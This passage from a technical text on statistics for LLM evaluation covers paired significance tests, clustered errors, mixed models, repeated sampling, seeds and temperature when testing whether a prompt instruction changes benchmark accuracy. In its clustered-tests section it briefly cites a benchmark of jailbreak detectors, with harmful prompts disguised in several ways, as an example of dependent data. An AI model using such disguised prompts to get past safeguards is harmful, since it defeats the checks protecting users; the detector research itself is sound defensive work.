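| 20 | 5 | 5% | −4.9 to −1.1 | 0.004 |
| 40 | 25 | 13% | −6.1 to +0.1 | 0.08 |
| 90 | 75 | 33% | −8.0 to +2.0 | 0.28 |

If the instruction had no effect on accuracy, 15 losses and no gains would be very unlikely, but 90 losses and 75 gains would not be unusual. Two published accuracies are therefore not enough to tell whether a drop is significant.

Turnover can also be high when accuracy stays the same. Kübler and colleagues used 25,282 questions to test versions of Llama 3.1 8B that stored numbers less precisely to save memory or computing time. One version changed the result on 8.7% of the questions, but its accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of the original. Another changed the result on 9.0% and lost 0.8 points, with a p-value of 0.00002. Turnover alone would not show that the second version lost more accuracy. The study changed the model's arithmetic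 rather than its prompt, but the same calculation applies to prompts.

A net change near zero means only that the average score stayed about the same. If an instruction makes a model fail 50 long tasks it used to pass and pass 50 short tasks it used to fail, McNemar's test cannot detect the change, because it compares only the total numbers of losses and gains.

Turnover would reflect such a change, but it also includes prediction noise. If the model answers a question correctly half the time, the result will change in half of all reruns of the same prompt. Under the U-shaped distribution that Wang fitted to success probabilities, two runs of one prompt at 80% accuracy would disagree on about 16% of the questions, or 80 out of 500. The example has only 65 discordant pairs, so they are no evidence that the instruction altered individual results. To interpret turnover, an evaluator needs to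 know how much turnover reruns of prompt A and harmless paraphrases each produce.

Turnover in correctness also misses changes that don't affect whether an answer is correct, such as when the model replaces one wrong answer with another or writes a correct program in a different style. Measuring those changes requires comparing the answers themselves.

Since only discordant pairs affect McNemar's test, Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions whose results are unlikely to change. They ran the uncompressed model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro and found 5,604 whose result never varied. Dropping these reduced the compute needed and kept most of the changes caused by compression, but about 14% of the changes in one compressed version were on the dropped questions. This shortcut is riskier for comparing prompts, because an instruction might break tasks that the model otherwise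 always solves. The accuracy difference on the remaining questions would also be larger than on the full benchmark.

### Benchmarks with few questions

The intervals above rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that evaluators should not rely on it with fewer than a few hundred questions. Many demanding benchmarks are smaller than that because expert questions and realistic tasks are expensive to produce.

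The usual 95% interval fails most visibly at the extremes. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the estimated variance is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's formula gives 84% to 100%. In a paired comparison without discordant pairs, the usual interval for the effect likewise contains only zero. Yet if none of 50 questions changes its result between prompts, an exact calculation still allows for changes on as many as 7% of similar questions.

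To measure less obvious failures, Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew 100 true accuracies at random, generated 200 sets of results for each accuracy and size, and counted how often the intervals contained the true value. For a single model and 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained it 92.5% of the time. Coverage for bootstrap intervals was also below 95%. In paired comparisons, where the two models' simulated scores were usually positively correlated, every method except the Bayesian ones performed badly on the smallest benchmarks.

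For a single accuracy, they recommend Wilson's formula or a Bayesian interval. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the same kind of coin-toss calculation as the exact McNemar test, is guaranteed to contain the true value at least 95% of the time but is usually wider than necessary. They also tested t-based intervals for the difference between two independent models. These contained the true value more often than intervals based on the normal distribution, but were too wide to be useful on very small benchmarks.

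A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible true values, and updates it with the data. For paired results, Bowyer and colleagues draw 10,000 combinations of two accuracies and a correlation from a broad prior. They weight each combination by how probable it makes the observed two-by-two table, then resample in proportion to the weights. The middle 95% of the resampled differences in accuracy (B minus A) is the interval. The share of differences below zero estimates the probability that B is worse than A, which a p-value cannot provide.

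A simpler calculation of the same kind works for the 500-question example. If every long-run share of losses among discordant pairs is equally plausible beforehand, 40 losses and 25 gains give a 97% probability that the instruction lowers accuracy. That prior puts no extra probability on an effect at or near zero, so an evaluator who expects most instructions to be harmless should get a lower probability.

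An unpaired Bayesian interval, which Bowyer and colleagues describe as a reasonable and simpler alternative, is a poor choice for comparing two prompts on one model because it loses the precision gained from pairing.

Wang replies that with 100 questions the errors are "only significant in the tails", meaning for very improbable results. The simulations partly support this. An interval that misses the true value 7.5% of the time instead of 5% is a modest problem for a single test at the usual threshold. The problem is more serious when a conclusion depends on a p-value of 0.001, because small errors in the approximation can change a p-value that small severalfold.

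The reliability of paired normal intervals also depends on the size of the true effect. When Bowyer and colleagues gave both simulated models the same accuracy, these intervals contained the true difference about as often as Bayesian ones, but the Bayesian intervals were more reliable when the accuracies differed. The normal approximation therefore seems better for testing whether an effect exists than for measuring its size. The results of Fagerland and colleagues also suggest this, because the original McNemar test uses a normal approximation and its false positive rate stayed below 5.4% with as few as 10 pairs.

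An example in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) shows how widely significance tests can differ on a tiny benchmark. Of the 20 problems, 8 are solved only by one method and 1 only by the other. The normal approximation with the observed variance gives a p-value of 0.006, the mid-p test 0.02 and the exact test 0.04. All three are below 0.05, but the normal approximation makes the evidence look much stronger than the exact test does.

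For testing, the number of discordant pairs matters more than the number of questions. The exact test cannot reach significance with fewer than six discordant pairs, even if all are losses. If an instruction changes the result on 3% of questions, a benchmark of 100 questions will yield about three discordant pairs, too few for any version of the test to establish much.

The better methods run in a fraction of a second, so evaluators have little reason to use the normal approximation on small benchmarks. But these methods do not make a small benchmark precise. With 100 questions and the same proportions of losses and gains as in the 500-question example, the uncorrected paired interval would be about ±7 points, already too wide to distinguish a three-point loss from no change. For single scores at that size, Bowyer and colleagues measured undercoverage that corresponds to an interval about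 10% too narrow. Correcting a similar error here would widen the interval by less than a point on each side.

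## Repeated answers and related questions as dependent evidence

The paired tests assume independent observations, but evaluation data often violate this assumption because the model answers each question several times or the benchmark contains groups of related questions, such as several about one text. Positively correlated observations carry less information than the same number of independent ones, so a formula that ignores the correlation usually gives too small a standard error.

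### Ten answers to one question

The unit of analysis is what counts as one observation in the calculation. For a claim about accuracy on questions beyond those tested, it should be the question, or the group if the questions come in groups. If a model always solves a question, ten answers to it provide no more information about other questions than one answer does. Ten answers to a question the model solves half the time give a better estimate of that probability, but still for only one question.

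In Miller's example with evenly spread probabilities of success, 400 questions with K = 10 answers each give 4,000 scores. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of √(0.25/4,000), or 0.8 points. Averaging the scores on each question first gives 1.6 points, twice as much, so the 4,000 answers are only as informative as single answers to 1,000 different questions.

The design effect is the factor by which dependence multiplies the variance. For K answers per question it is 1 + (K − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same question. Here K is 10 and ρ is 1/3, the share of the variance that comes from data noise, so the design effect is 4 and the standard error doubles.

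When an evaluator compares two prompts, the relevant correlation is between paired differences on the same question. This correlation is zero if the instruction changes the probability of success by the same amount on every question, and the evaluator can then safely pool all the answers. Evaluators rarely know in advance whether this holds, but averaging by question works either way. Counting repeated measurements of one unit as separate units is called pseudo-replication.

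### Clustered standard errors for paired differences

Averaging by question does not help when the questions themselves are related. Several questions about one passage may all become harder if an instruction makes the model skim it. A clustered standard error allows for this. Let dᵢ be the paired difference on question i, averaged over the K answers if there are several, and let d̄ be the mean of all n differences. Miller's formula is

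SE = (1/n) × √[Σ over clusters of Σᵢ Σⱼ (dᵢ − d̄)(dⱼ − d̄)]

where i and j each run over all the questions in a cluster. When i and j are the same question, the product is a squared deviation, and these squares alone give the ordinary paired standard error. The other products are the cross terms. A cross term is positive if two questions in a cluster both deviate from the mean in the same direction, and negative if they deviate in opposite directions.

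Take an invented benchmark with four passages and two questions about each. The model loses three questions under prompt B and gains one, so the mean difference is −2/8 = −0.25:

| Passage | Differences | Deviations from the mean | Squares | Cross terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1, −1 | −0.75, −0.75 | 1.125 | +1.125 |
| 2 | −1, 0 | −0.75, +0.25 | 0.625 | −0.375 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | +0.25, +0.25 | 0.125 | +0.125 |
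| 4 | +1, 0 | +1.25, +0.25 | 1.625 | +0.625 |
| Total | | | 3.5 | +1.5 |

The standard error is √3.5/8, or 23 percentage points, without the cross terms and √5/8, or 28 points, with them. The two would be equal if the cross terms added up to zero. Four passages are enough to show the arithmetic but too few to trust the result, because the formula estimates the variance from only four groups.

Miller measured the difference on real benchmarks with Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains the same mathematics problems in ten languages. The last column divides the number of questions by the square of the ratio:

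| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error divided by naive error | Equivalent number of independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

These ratios apply to the scores of single models. Pairing cancels much of the difficulty that questions in a cluster share, but the effect of a change can also be similar within clusters. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured the resulting design effect for pairs of neighbouring models on an MMLU-Pro leaderboard, with the benchmark's 14 subjects as clusters. The median was 1.88, which makes the standard error 1.4 times as large. For one pair it was 31.5, which makes the standard error 5.6 times as large, because the gap between the models came mostly from particular subjects. An instruction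 that harms only some subjects would inflate the standard error in the same way. The clusters held about 859 questions each, so a correlation of only 0.001 between differences within a cluster nearly doubles the variance.

The choice of clusters should depend on how the benchmark was built and what the evaluator wants to claim. If its creators picked passages and then wrote questions about each, the passage is the cluster. Someone who wants to generalize to new subjects should also cluster by subject, but someone interested only in the same 14 subjects need not. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* also tried grouping questions into difficulty quartiles by how many models solved them, which left all nine comparisons unresolved. That grouping is a useful stress test but a poor basis for an error bar, because benchmark questions aren't sampled that way.

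Some clusters of related questions are unlabelled. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) looked for them using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It found signs of clustering in every benchmark it examined. Sets of adversarial prompts are especially prone to clustering because their writers often produce many variants that target the same weakness. These near-duplicates add little information beyond the first prompt.

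### Rude and polite prompts

Research on prompt tone shows how the unit of analysis can change a conclusion. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) gave GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones, from very polite to very rude, and ran the questions ten times in each tone. The neutral version had no prefix, and one of the very rude prefixes was "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Average accuracy was 80.8% with very polite prompts and 84.8% with very rude ones.

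Each question is worth two percentage points, so the gap is two questions, an average of 42.4 correct answers compared with 40.4. Dobariya and Kumar tested it by applying paired t-tests to the accuracies of the ten runs per tone. Eight of the ten pairs of tones differed significantly, before any correction for ten comparisons. They reported a p-value of 0.0 for the two extreme tones.

These tests treat ten runs of the same 50 questions as the sample, so they account only for prediction noise. Every run with very polite prompts had 40 or 41 correct answers, which implies that prediction noise made up only about 3% of the variance of a single run's score. On most questions, GPT-4o must have been right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time. The standard error of the average very polite score is about 0.3 percentage points for accuracy on these 50 questions, but about 5.5 points for accuracy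 on similar questions in general.

Pairing by question would reduce the uncertainty about the gap, but the paper does not report results by question. Suppose the very rude prefixes turned two questions from always wrong to always right and changed nothing else. Every run would show a gain of two questions, so a run-level test would leave no uncertainty about the gain. An exact McNemar test would have only two discordant pairs and would give a p-value of 0.5.

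Dobariya and Kumar's analysis is defensible as a test of accuracy on their benchmark. Their null hypothesis refers to accuracy "on the 50-question test", and ten runs are enough to show that GPT-4o, at the time, did better on those questions with the very rude prefixes. They also list the small number of questions as a limitation. But their tests do not support their broader conclusion that rude tones lead to better results than polite ones.

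Later experiments by the same researchers did not reproduce the gap. Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in a longer paper also called *Mind Your Tone*, reran what appears to be the same set of 50 questions and added 570 questions from MMLU. Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, tested seven tones on 570 MMLU questions. The table shows GPT-4o's average accuracy over ten runs:

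| Experiment | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Very rude minus very polite (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 questions, 2025 | 80.8% | 82.2% | 84.8% | +4.0 |
| 50 questions, February 2026 | 82.2% | 80.4% | 82.6% | +0.4 |
| 570 questions, published May 2026 | 81.0% | 81.3% | 81.2% | +0.2 |
| 570 questions with reasoning, published July 2026 | 88.5% | 87.8% | 88.2% | −0.3 |

The February rerun weakens even the narrow claim about the 50 questions. Something other than the choice of questions must have changed, perhaps the model behind the service or its settings, and ten runs made close together cannot reveal such a change. Dobariya and Kumar attribute GPT-4o's new range of 80.4 to 82.6% to noise, although both extreme tones scored significantly better than neutral in their run-level tests.

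In the July experiment, accuracy across the seven tones ranged from 87.84% for neutral to 89.04% for rude. The experiment was not an exact replication of the 2025 study because the questions were different, every tone had a new prefix of about 20 words, and a system instruction told the model to reason step by step instead of giving only a letter. Kumar and Dobariya also set the temperature to 0. Even the neutral prompt now had a prefix, and its request for a single letter conflicted with the instruction to reason.

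The run-level test again found a significant effect of tone on GPT-4o's accuracy. Counting only prediction noise, the published runs give a standard error of about 0.3 points for the 1.2-point gap between rude and neutral tones. If the effect of tone varied between questions with a standard deviation of about 13 points, the gap would no longer be significant when generalised to similar questions. The paper does not report how much the effect varied.

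Run-level tests don't work when a model always gives the same answers, because any difference between two tones, even one question, would look infinitely significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite showed no variation between runs in either of the 2026 papers, and Kumar and Dobariya therefore call the run-level tests for this model not meaningful.

The May paper instead used McNemar's test on the 570 questions for Flash Lite. The polite prefix raised the model's accuracy by 2.1 points, which was not significant after correction. For the related Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose answers did vary, the paper used run-level tests. A gain of only 0.5 points from the polite prefix counted as significant there because those tests ignored data noise.

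Tone can still matter under a question-level analysis. In the July experiment, Flash Lite scored 88.25% with the neutral prefix and 85.26% with the rude one, a loss of 17 questions. Kumar and Dobariya counted 25 questions that it got wrong only with the rude prefix, so there must have been 8 that it got wrong only with the neutral one. The mid-p McNemar test on these counts gives a p-value of 0.003. That p-value overstates the evidence somewhat, because the two prefixes were the best and worst of seven tones, but the July experiment is still better evidence for an effect of tone than the 2025 result.

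In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) treated each question as the unit of analysis. They put 1,446 questions on six subjects to GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout in three tones, using prefixes from the earlier 2025 study. They averaged ten answers per question and tone, then computed confidence intervals from the differences between tones on the same question. Only 4 of the 54 comparisons within individual subjects were significant, and chance alone would produce about three. After they combined the subjects into two domains, 3 of 18 comparisons were significant.

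Cai and colleagues report differences mostly in the opposite direction from the 2025 result, with very rude prompts doing worse in 27 of 36 comparisons. This is weaker evidence than 27 heads in 36 coin tosses, because each set of very rude answers appears in two comparisons and all three models answered the same questions. Several printed intervals are also not centred on their estimates, which suggests errors in the tables.

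Their intervals give a rough idea of what a question-level analysis of the 2025 study would have found. For GPT-4o mini, the interval for the difference between very polite and very rude prompts was ±1.3 points on 431 science questions and ±1.0 points on 1,015 humanities questions. With the same variability, it would be about ±4 to ±5 points on 50 questions, so GPT-4o's four-point gap would have been borderline significant at best.

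### Clustered tests and resampling

McNemar's test also has a clustered version, which uses the net change in each cluster (gains minus losses). If the clusters are the same size, the statistic is the square of the total net change divided by the sum of the squared net changes. In the example with four passages, the net changes are −2, −1, 0 and +1, so the statistic is 4/6 = 0.67. The original McNemar test, with three losses and one gain, gives 4/4 = 1. With one question per cluster, the two tests are identical.

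*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) uses a clustered McNemar test to compare systems that detect harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards). One of its datasets disguises each of 620 harmful prompts in nine ways and has a median design effect of 1.8. Another applies up to 843 attack configurations to each of ten harmful requests and has a design effect of about 53, so its more than 8,000 harmful prompts carry about as much information as 160 independent ones.

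Ten pairs of jailbreak detectors differed significantly under the ordinary test, but two of them no longer did after clustering. The gaps for those two pairs were 1.3 and 0.9 points, and clustering widened their intervals without changing the estimates. The other eight pairs remained significantly different, and most had larger gaps.

A cluster bootstrap also accounts for dependence, by drawing whole clusters at random instead of single questions. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) used one to check a pooled McNemar test that had treated 444 results from 141 prompts as independent. The method under test improved 86 results and harmed 6, a net gain of 80. Resampling whole prompts gave an interval of 62 to 99 for the net gain, compared with about 63 to 97 if the 444 results were independent. Dependence barely widened the interval here, which the researchers could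 only learn by checking.

In a clustered permutation test, the evaluator swaps the labels A and B for a whole cluster at once. *IBBench-Light* (2026) has 12 base tasks with 12 variants each. Each base task is a cluster, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible patterns of swaps, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/4,096. Adding more variants per task does not lower this minimum. With only four clusters, the minimum would be 2/16, or 0.125, so the test could never reach significance at the 0.05 level. *IBBench-Light* also recalculates its results with each base task left out in turn, to check whether they depend on a single task, and warns that 12 designed tasks do not support claims about a wider population.

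A simpler approach reduces each cluster to one result. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, runs each test scenario three times and takes a majority vote under each condition before applying McNemar's test. The votes are independent if the scenarios are, but they miss some changes, since a scenario that falls from three successes to two still counts as a success. The benchmark's main analysis captures these changes by using the difference between conditions in the number of successful runs per scenario.

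### Mixed-effects models

The methods above adjust the standard error for dependence. A mixed-effects model describes the dependence explicitly. For right-or-wrong answers, the usual choice is a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). A simple version for comparing two prompts is

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b·t + uᵢ + vᵢ·t

Here p is the probability of a correct answer to question i, and t is 0 under prompt A and 1 under prompt B. The left side is the log-odds of success, which can take any value while p stays between 0 and 1. The coefficient b is the instruction's typical effect. The random intercept uᵢ makes question i easier or harder than average, and the random slope vᵢ makes the instruction's effect on it larger or smaller. Analysts usually assume that both are normally distributed across questions, and the software estimates their spread. Related questions can share additional random terms.

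The random slope is needed to generalize a side effect to other questions. A model with only a random intercept lets questions differ in difficulty but assumes that the instruction shifts the log-odds equally on every question. If the true effect varies, more answers to the same questions will make the estimate look too precise, which is a form of pseudo-replication. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which compares models with and without web search, includes a random intercept for each prompt to account for repeated runs. That intercept captures differences in difficulty between prompts, but not the possibility that web search helps on some prompts and hurts on others.

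Effects on log-odds need to be converted into percentage points. A log-odds shift of −0.18 lowers a probability of 80% to 77%, but lowers one of 98% only to 97.6%. The evaluator can calculate the predicted change in probability for each question and average the results.

GLMMs also estimate the difficulty of each question. In NIST's tests, chemistry questions in GPQA Diamond were especially hard for the language models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimates. Such a mismatch can point to faulty questions. GLMMs may improve precision less than NIST found when the comparison is between two prompts on one model, because pairing already removes much of the variation in difficulty and there are fewer results for estimating each question's difficulty.

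Keller and colleagues' approach requires reasonable assumptions about how difficulty varies and which observations are related. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data. A clustered standard error requires fewer assumptions, mainly that the clusters are independent and that there are many of them.

### Hierarchical Bayesian models

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian version from the UK AI Security Institute. Its models follow the nesting of the data, with repeated answers within questions, questions within subdomains, and subdomains within domains. They estimate all levels together and use partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate towards the average of related groups, most strongly for groups with little data. If an instruction appears to lower accuracy by 15 points on one task with 20 questions but hardly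 affects nine similar tasks, partial pooling will shrink the 15-point estimate. This protects against overreacting to a fluke but can understate a real problem confined to one task.

Partial pooling also changes what an overall score means. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. An average over all questions would be about 78%, while the hierarchical estimate is about 65%, midway between the domains. Luettgau and colleagues regard the simple average as an overestimate, but the two scores measure different things, because the simple average weights every question equally and the hierarchical estimate weights every domain equally.

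Evaluators need to choose the priors carefully. In the same example, the prior for the spread between domains favours values below about 0.1 on the log-odds scale, yet the two domains were about 1.8 apart. The thousands of answers overrode the prior, but it would matter far more with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, which is when Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method. They advise simulating data from the priors and checking that it looks plausible before fitting the model. The software fits the model approximately by drawing thousands of random samples, and the evaluator must check that separate chains of samples agree.

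Luettgau and colleagues compare two systems by their intervals, treating non-overlapping intervals as evidence of a difference and a narrow interval entirely inside a wider one as evidence of equivalence. This rule is unsuitable for detecting side effects. With few questions, both intervals can be so wide that one contains the other despite a large true difference, and comparing a separate interval for each prompt loses the advantage of pairing. The same model can provide an interval for the difference between the prompts, which avoids both problems.

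## Repeated sampling, random seeds and temperature

When a single run doesn't settle whether there is a side effect, an evaluator can often learn more by sampling several answers to each of the same questions. In the 500-question example, the paired 95% interval for the effect was −3.0 ± 3.1 points. If most of that width comes from prediction noise, repeated sampling can make the interval much narrower.

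### How many answers to sample

Let P be the prediction variance of the paired difference and D its data variance. The random parts of independent answers partly cancel, so averaging K answers per question and prompt reduces the prediction variance to P/K but leaves D unchanged. The standard error is therefore

SE = √((D + P/K)/n)

Suppose that 0.11 of the example's paired variance of 0.13 comes from predictions and 0.02 from questions. A data variance of 0.02 means that the true effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of about 14 points. The interval then narrows as follows (calculated from the unrounded variance of 0.1291):

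| Answers per question and prompt (K) | Total answers | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | ±3.1 |
| 2 | 2,000 | ±2.4 |
| 5 | 5,000 | ±1.8 |
| 10 | 10,000 | ±1.5 |
| 20 | 20,000 | ±1.4 |
| 100 | 100,000 | ±1.3 |
| Unlimited | | ±1.2 |

With K = 10, a three-point drop would be clearly significant. But the extra answers will also change the estimate, so the drop may be smaller or larger than three points.

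Miller's rule is that further sampling has little effect once P/K is much smaller than D. P/K equals D when K = P/D, which is 5.5 in the example, and the standard error is then still 41% above its minimum. Five times as many answers, about 28 per question, bring it within 10% of the minimum. For a claim about benchmark accuracy alone, D drops out of the standard error, which keeps shrinking as K grows.

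Comparing two prompts usually justifies sampling more answers per question than measuring a single score does, because pairing cancels data noise but not prediction noise. In Miller's example with evenly spread probabilities of success, the prediction variance of a single score is only twice the data variance, so two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. For the two closely related training runs on SWE-bench Verified, the prediction variance was about 36 times the data variance. Wang calculates that averaging 36 answers per question would shrink the standard error to about a quarter of what a single answer gives. On HumanEval, averaging lowers the difference needed for significance between two typical models from about 8 points to between 2 and 4.

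New questions are better than repeated answers if they take no more resources. With 5,000 answers per prompt, asking 500 questions ten times each gives an uncertainty of ±1.5 points, while asking 5,000 questions once each gives ±1.0. Repeated sampling is most useful when no new questions are available.

### Estimating the split from a pilot run

To choose K, the evaluator needs estimates of P and D, and a pilot run with a few answers per question can provide both. The correction for the prediction noise left in the averages, which Wang calls the small-K correction, takes this form for paired differences:

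D ≈ Var(d̄ᵢ) − (1/K) × mean(v_A,i + v_B,i)

Here d̄ᵢ is the averaged difference on question i, and v_A,i and v_B,i are the variances of the question's K scores under prompts A and B, computed with K − 1 in the denominator. Some software divides by K instead, in which case the factor in front must be 1/(K − 1).

In a pilot with K = 5, the averaged differences in the example would have a variance of about 0.02 + 0.11/5 = 0.042, more than twice the true D. An evaluator who skipped the correction would conclude that repeated sampling could not narrow the interval below ±1.8 points, when the true limit is ±1.2. Adding questions does not fix the error, because each one contributes the same kind of bias. The corrected estimate can be negative when D is small, which means only that the pilot data were insufficient to distinguish D from zero.

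The correction applies only to the variance split. The standard error of the measured effect is still √(Var(d̄ᵢ)/n), with nothing subtracted, because the prediction noise left after averaging is part of the uncertainty.

### What a random seed fixes

A seed is a number that determines the sequence of random numbers a program draws. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) describes how seeds work in vLLM, a program for running language models. At each step, vLLM draws one random number for every token in the vocabulary, divides each token's probability by its random number and picks the token with the largest result.

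Suppose the model gives "return" a probability of 0.7 and "print" 0.2, ignoring all other tokens, and the seed produces the numbers 1.4 and 0.3. vLLM divides each probability by its random number, which gives 0.5 and 0.67, and writes "print" because it has the larger result. If an added instruction changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.1, the same random numbers give 0.57 and 0.33, and vLLM writes "return". The seed fixes the random numbers, but the token also depends on the probabilities, which depend on the prompt.

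Once the two answers diverge, their later tokens follow different text, so the token probabilities differ more. Corresponding parts of the answers can also fall at different positions. If one answer opens with an extra sentence, the random numbers used to choose the function's name under prompt A may be used to choose part of a comment under prompt B. A request for brevity causes this kind of shift by design. Running A and B with the same seed therefore does not give them the same sampling noise.

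Fixing the seed does not reduce the uncertainty about the effect. A run with seed 42 may be repeatable, but it is only one draw per question, and seed 43 could give a different result. Wang calls fixed seeds brittle because they work only on exactly the same model.

Using one seed for all questions can also make their answers dependent on each other. Ali had Qwen2.5-7B answer 500 multiple-choice questions 100 times, using a new seed for each pass but the same seed for every question within it. In some passes the random numbers favoured "B" on every question, in others "C". The shares of the four letters varied between passes 11.8 times as much as independent answers would, compared with 1.03 times when each answer had its own seed. The number of right answers per pass did not vary unusually, because a pass that favoured "B" gained on questions whose answer was "B" and lost on the rest. These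 gains and losses cancel only if the right answers are spread evenly over the letters. Giving every question and repetition its own seed avoids the problem.

### Coupled token generation

Sharing random numbers can help when the two conditions are similar enough. Statisticians call this technique common random numbers, and *Scoring What Matters* (2026) places its use on language models in that older literature. Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, applied it to comparisons between models. At each step, both models use the same random numbers to pick their next token. Each model's own distribution of answers stays the same, so the expected difference between their scores does too. Its variance changes as follows:

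Variance with independent draws = variance with shared draws + 2 × covariance of the scores under shared draws

The covariance here is between two scores on the same question, averaged over questions. If the models tend to be right or wrong on the same draws, the covariance is positive and sharing draws reduces the number of samples needed.

The same calculation applies to two prompts. Suppose an answer is one of two tokens, and the instruction lowers the probability of the right one from 50% to 40%. With independent draws, the answer changes from right to wrong in 30% of paired attempts and from wrong to right in 20%. With shared draws, it changes from right to wrong in 10% and never from wrong to right. The net change is −10 points either way, but the turnover falls from 50% to 10%.

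Benz and colleagues compared Llama models on multiple-choice questions about college computer science. Coupling the versions with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters cut the number of samples needed for a given estimation accuracy by 40%, and coupling more similar models cut it by up to 75%. Very different models had almost uncorrelated scores, and coupling them saved nothing. Coupling saved at least 10% of the samples for about 61% of Qwen model pairs on GSM8K, but for only about 32% on HumanEval, where the answers are programs.

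Coupling should work well for two prompts on one model, because the vocabulary and weights are the same, but it becomes less effective as answers get longer. If the two prompts led to the same token 99% of the time at each step, 37% of 100-token answers would be identical, but only 5% of 300-token answers. Coupling therefore seems most promising for short answers and instructions that barely change the probabilities. Benz and colleagues compared models, not prompts, so an evaluator should measure how much coupling reduces the variance in a pilot run before relying on it. If it halved the prediction variance in the 500-question example, K = 5 with coupling would give the same ±1.5 points as K = 10 without it.

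de Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025), in *Waste Not, Want Not*, addressed the problem of shifting positions. Their method ties the random numbers to tokens instead of positions, so that a word favoured in one answer is also favoured in the other, even if it comes later. They tested it on 300 questions and paraphrases of them. Combined with a technique that merges the model's probabilities over several wordings, it made the answers more similar, by around 10% in the best cases. That measures similarity of text, not the variance of benchmark scores. Merging the wordings also changes the model's probabilities, so it would be unsuitable for testing the effect of a wording.

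Coupling changes some parts of the analysis:

- The third answer under A now belongs with the third answer under B. The small-K correction must use the variance of these K differences in place of v_A,i + v_B,i.
- Turnover and win rates are no longer comparable with those from independent draws. Benz and colleagues found that coupling changed the ranking of models when a judge picked the better of two answers.
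- Identical answers need no scoring if only the average difference matters, because their scores cancel. *Scoring What Matters* uses this to reduce the cost of grading.

The method also requires control over how the software picks tokens, so people outside the company that runs a model can usually apply it only if the model's weights are downloadable.

### Next-token probabilities

If the answer is a single token and the model writes no reasoning first, the evaluator can read the probability of the right token directly and use it as the question's score. If that probability is 0.62 under prompt A and 0.58 under prompt B, the paired difference is exactly −0.04. Measuring that difference by sampling, to within a standard error of one percentage point, would take about 4,800 answers per prompt. As Miller points out, using the probabilities removes prediction variance altogether, whereas resampling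 can only reduce it. Data noise remains, and the usual paired standard error applies to the new scores.

Comparing the first-token probabilities of the answer letters works only if the instruction doesn't change the form of the answer. A request for a friendly tone might make the model open with "Sure" instead of a letter. The probability of the right letter would then fall sharply, even if the model would have given that letter a few words later. This problem can be detected by checking how much probability falls on tokens other than the answer options, but dividing by the total probability of the options hides it, because the result measures what the model would answer if it had to start with a letter.

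Next-token scoring is also unsuitable for models that reason before answering, because the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning they happen to write. In principle it would work for many multiple-choice benchmarks, but not for coding tasks, where a request for brevity is most likely to do harm.

### Temperature zero as a remedy

Before drawing a token, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most probable token approaches 1.

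Evaluators often set the temperature to zero to remove sampling noise. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gives this as one reason for using temperature zero, but notes that the output is still not fully deterministic. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), which tests language models as reviewers of software requirements, found substantial variation between runs even at temperature zero.

Setting the temperature to zero would be a poor remedy for sampling noise even if it made runs perfectly repeatable. In Miller's true-or-false example, it raised the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, and averaging more answers per question cannot reduce that variance. With 400 questions and ten answers each, the standard error for a single prompt would be 1.6 percentage points at a temperature of 1 and 2.5 at zero.

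Setting the temperature to zero can also change the average score. Miller shows that if the probabilities of success are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions, temperature zero raises the expected score from 67% to 75% and multiplies the variance between questions by about five.

Testing at temperature zero can distort the effect of an instruction in the same way. On a true-or-false question, it exaggerates small changes that cross 50% and misses even large changes that don't. If an instruction lowers the chance of a right answer from 52% to 49%, the effect is −3 percentage points at a temperature of 1 and −100 points at zero. If it lowers the chance from 90% to 60%, the effect is −30 points at a temperature of 1, but there is no effect at zero.

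### Temperature as a factor

A test should start with the temperature the product uses, even if that is zero, because it determines what users experience. Other temperatures are worth testing if the developer may change the setting or wants to make a more general claim about the instruction.

An instruction's effect may differ between temperatures, which statisticians call an interaction. To test for one, the evaluator runs both prompts at both temperatures on the same questions and computes, for each question,

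(B − A at the second temperature) − (B − A at the first temperature)

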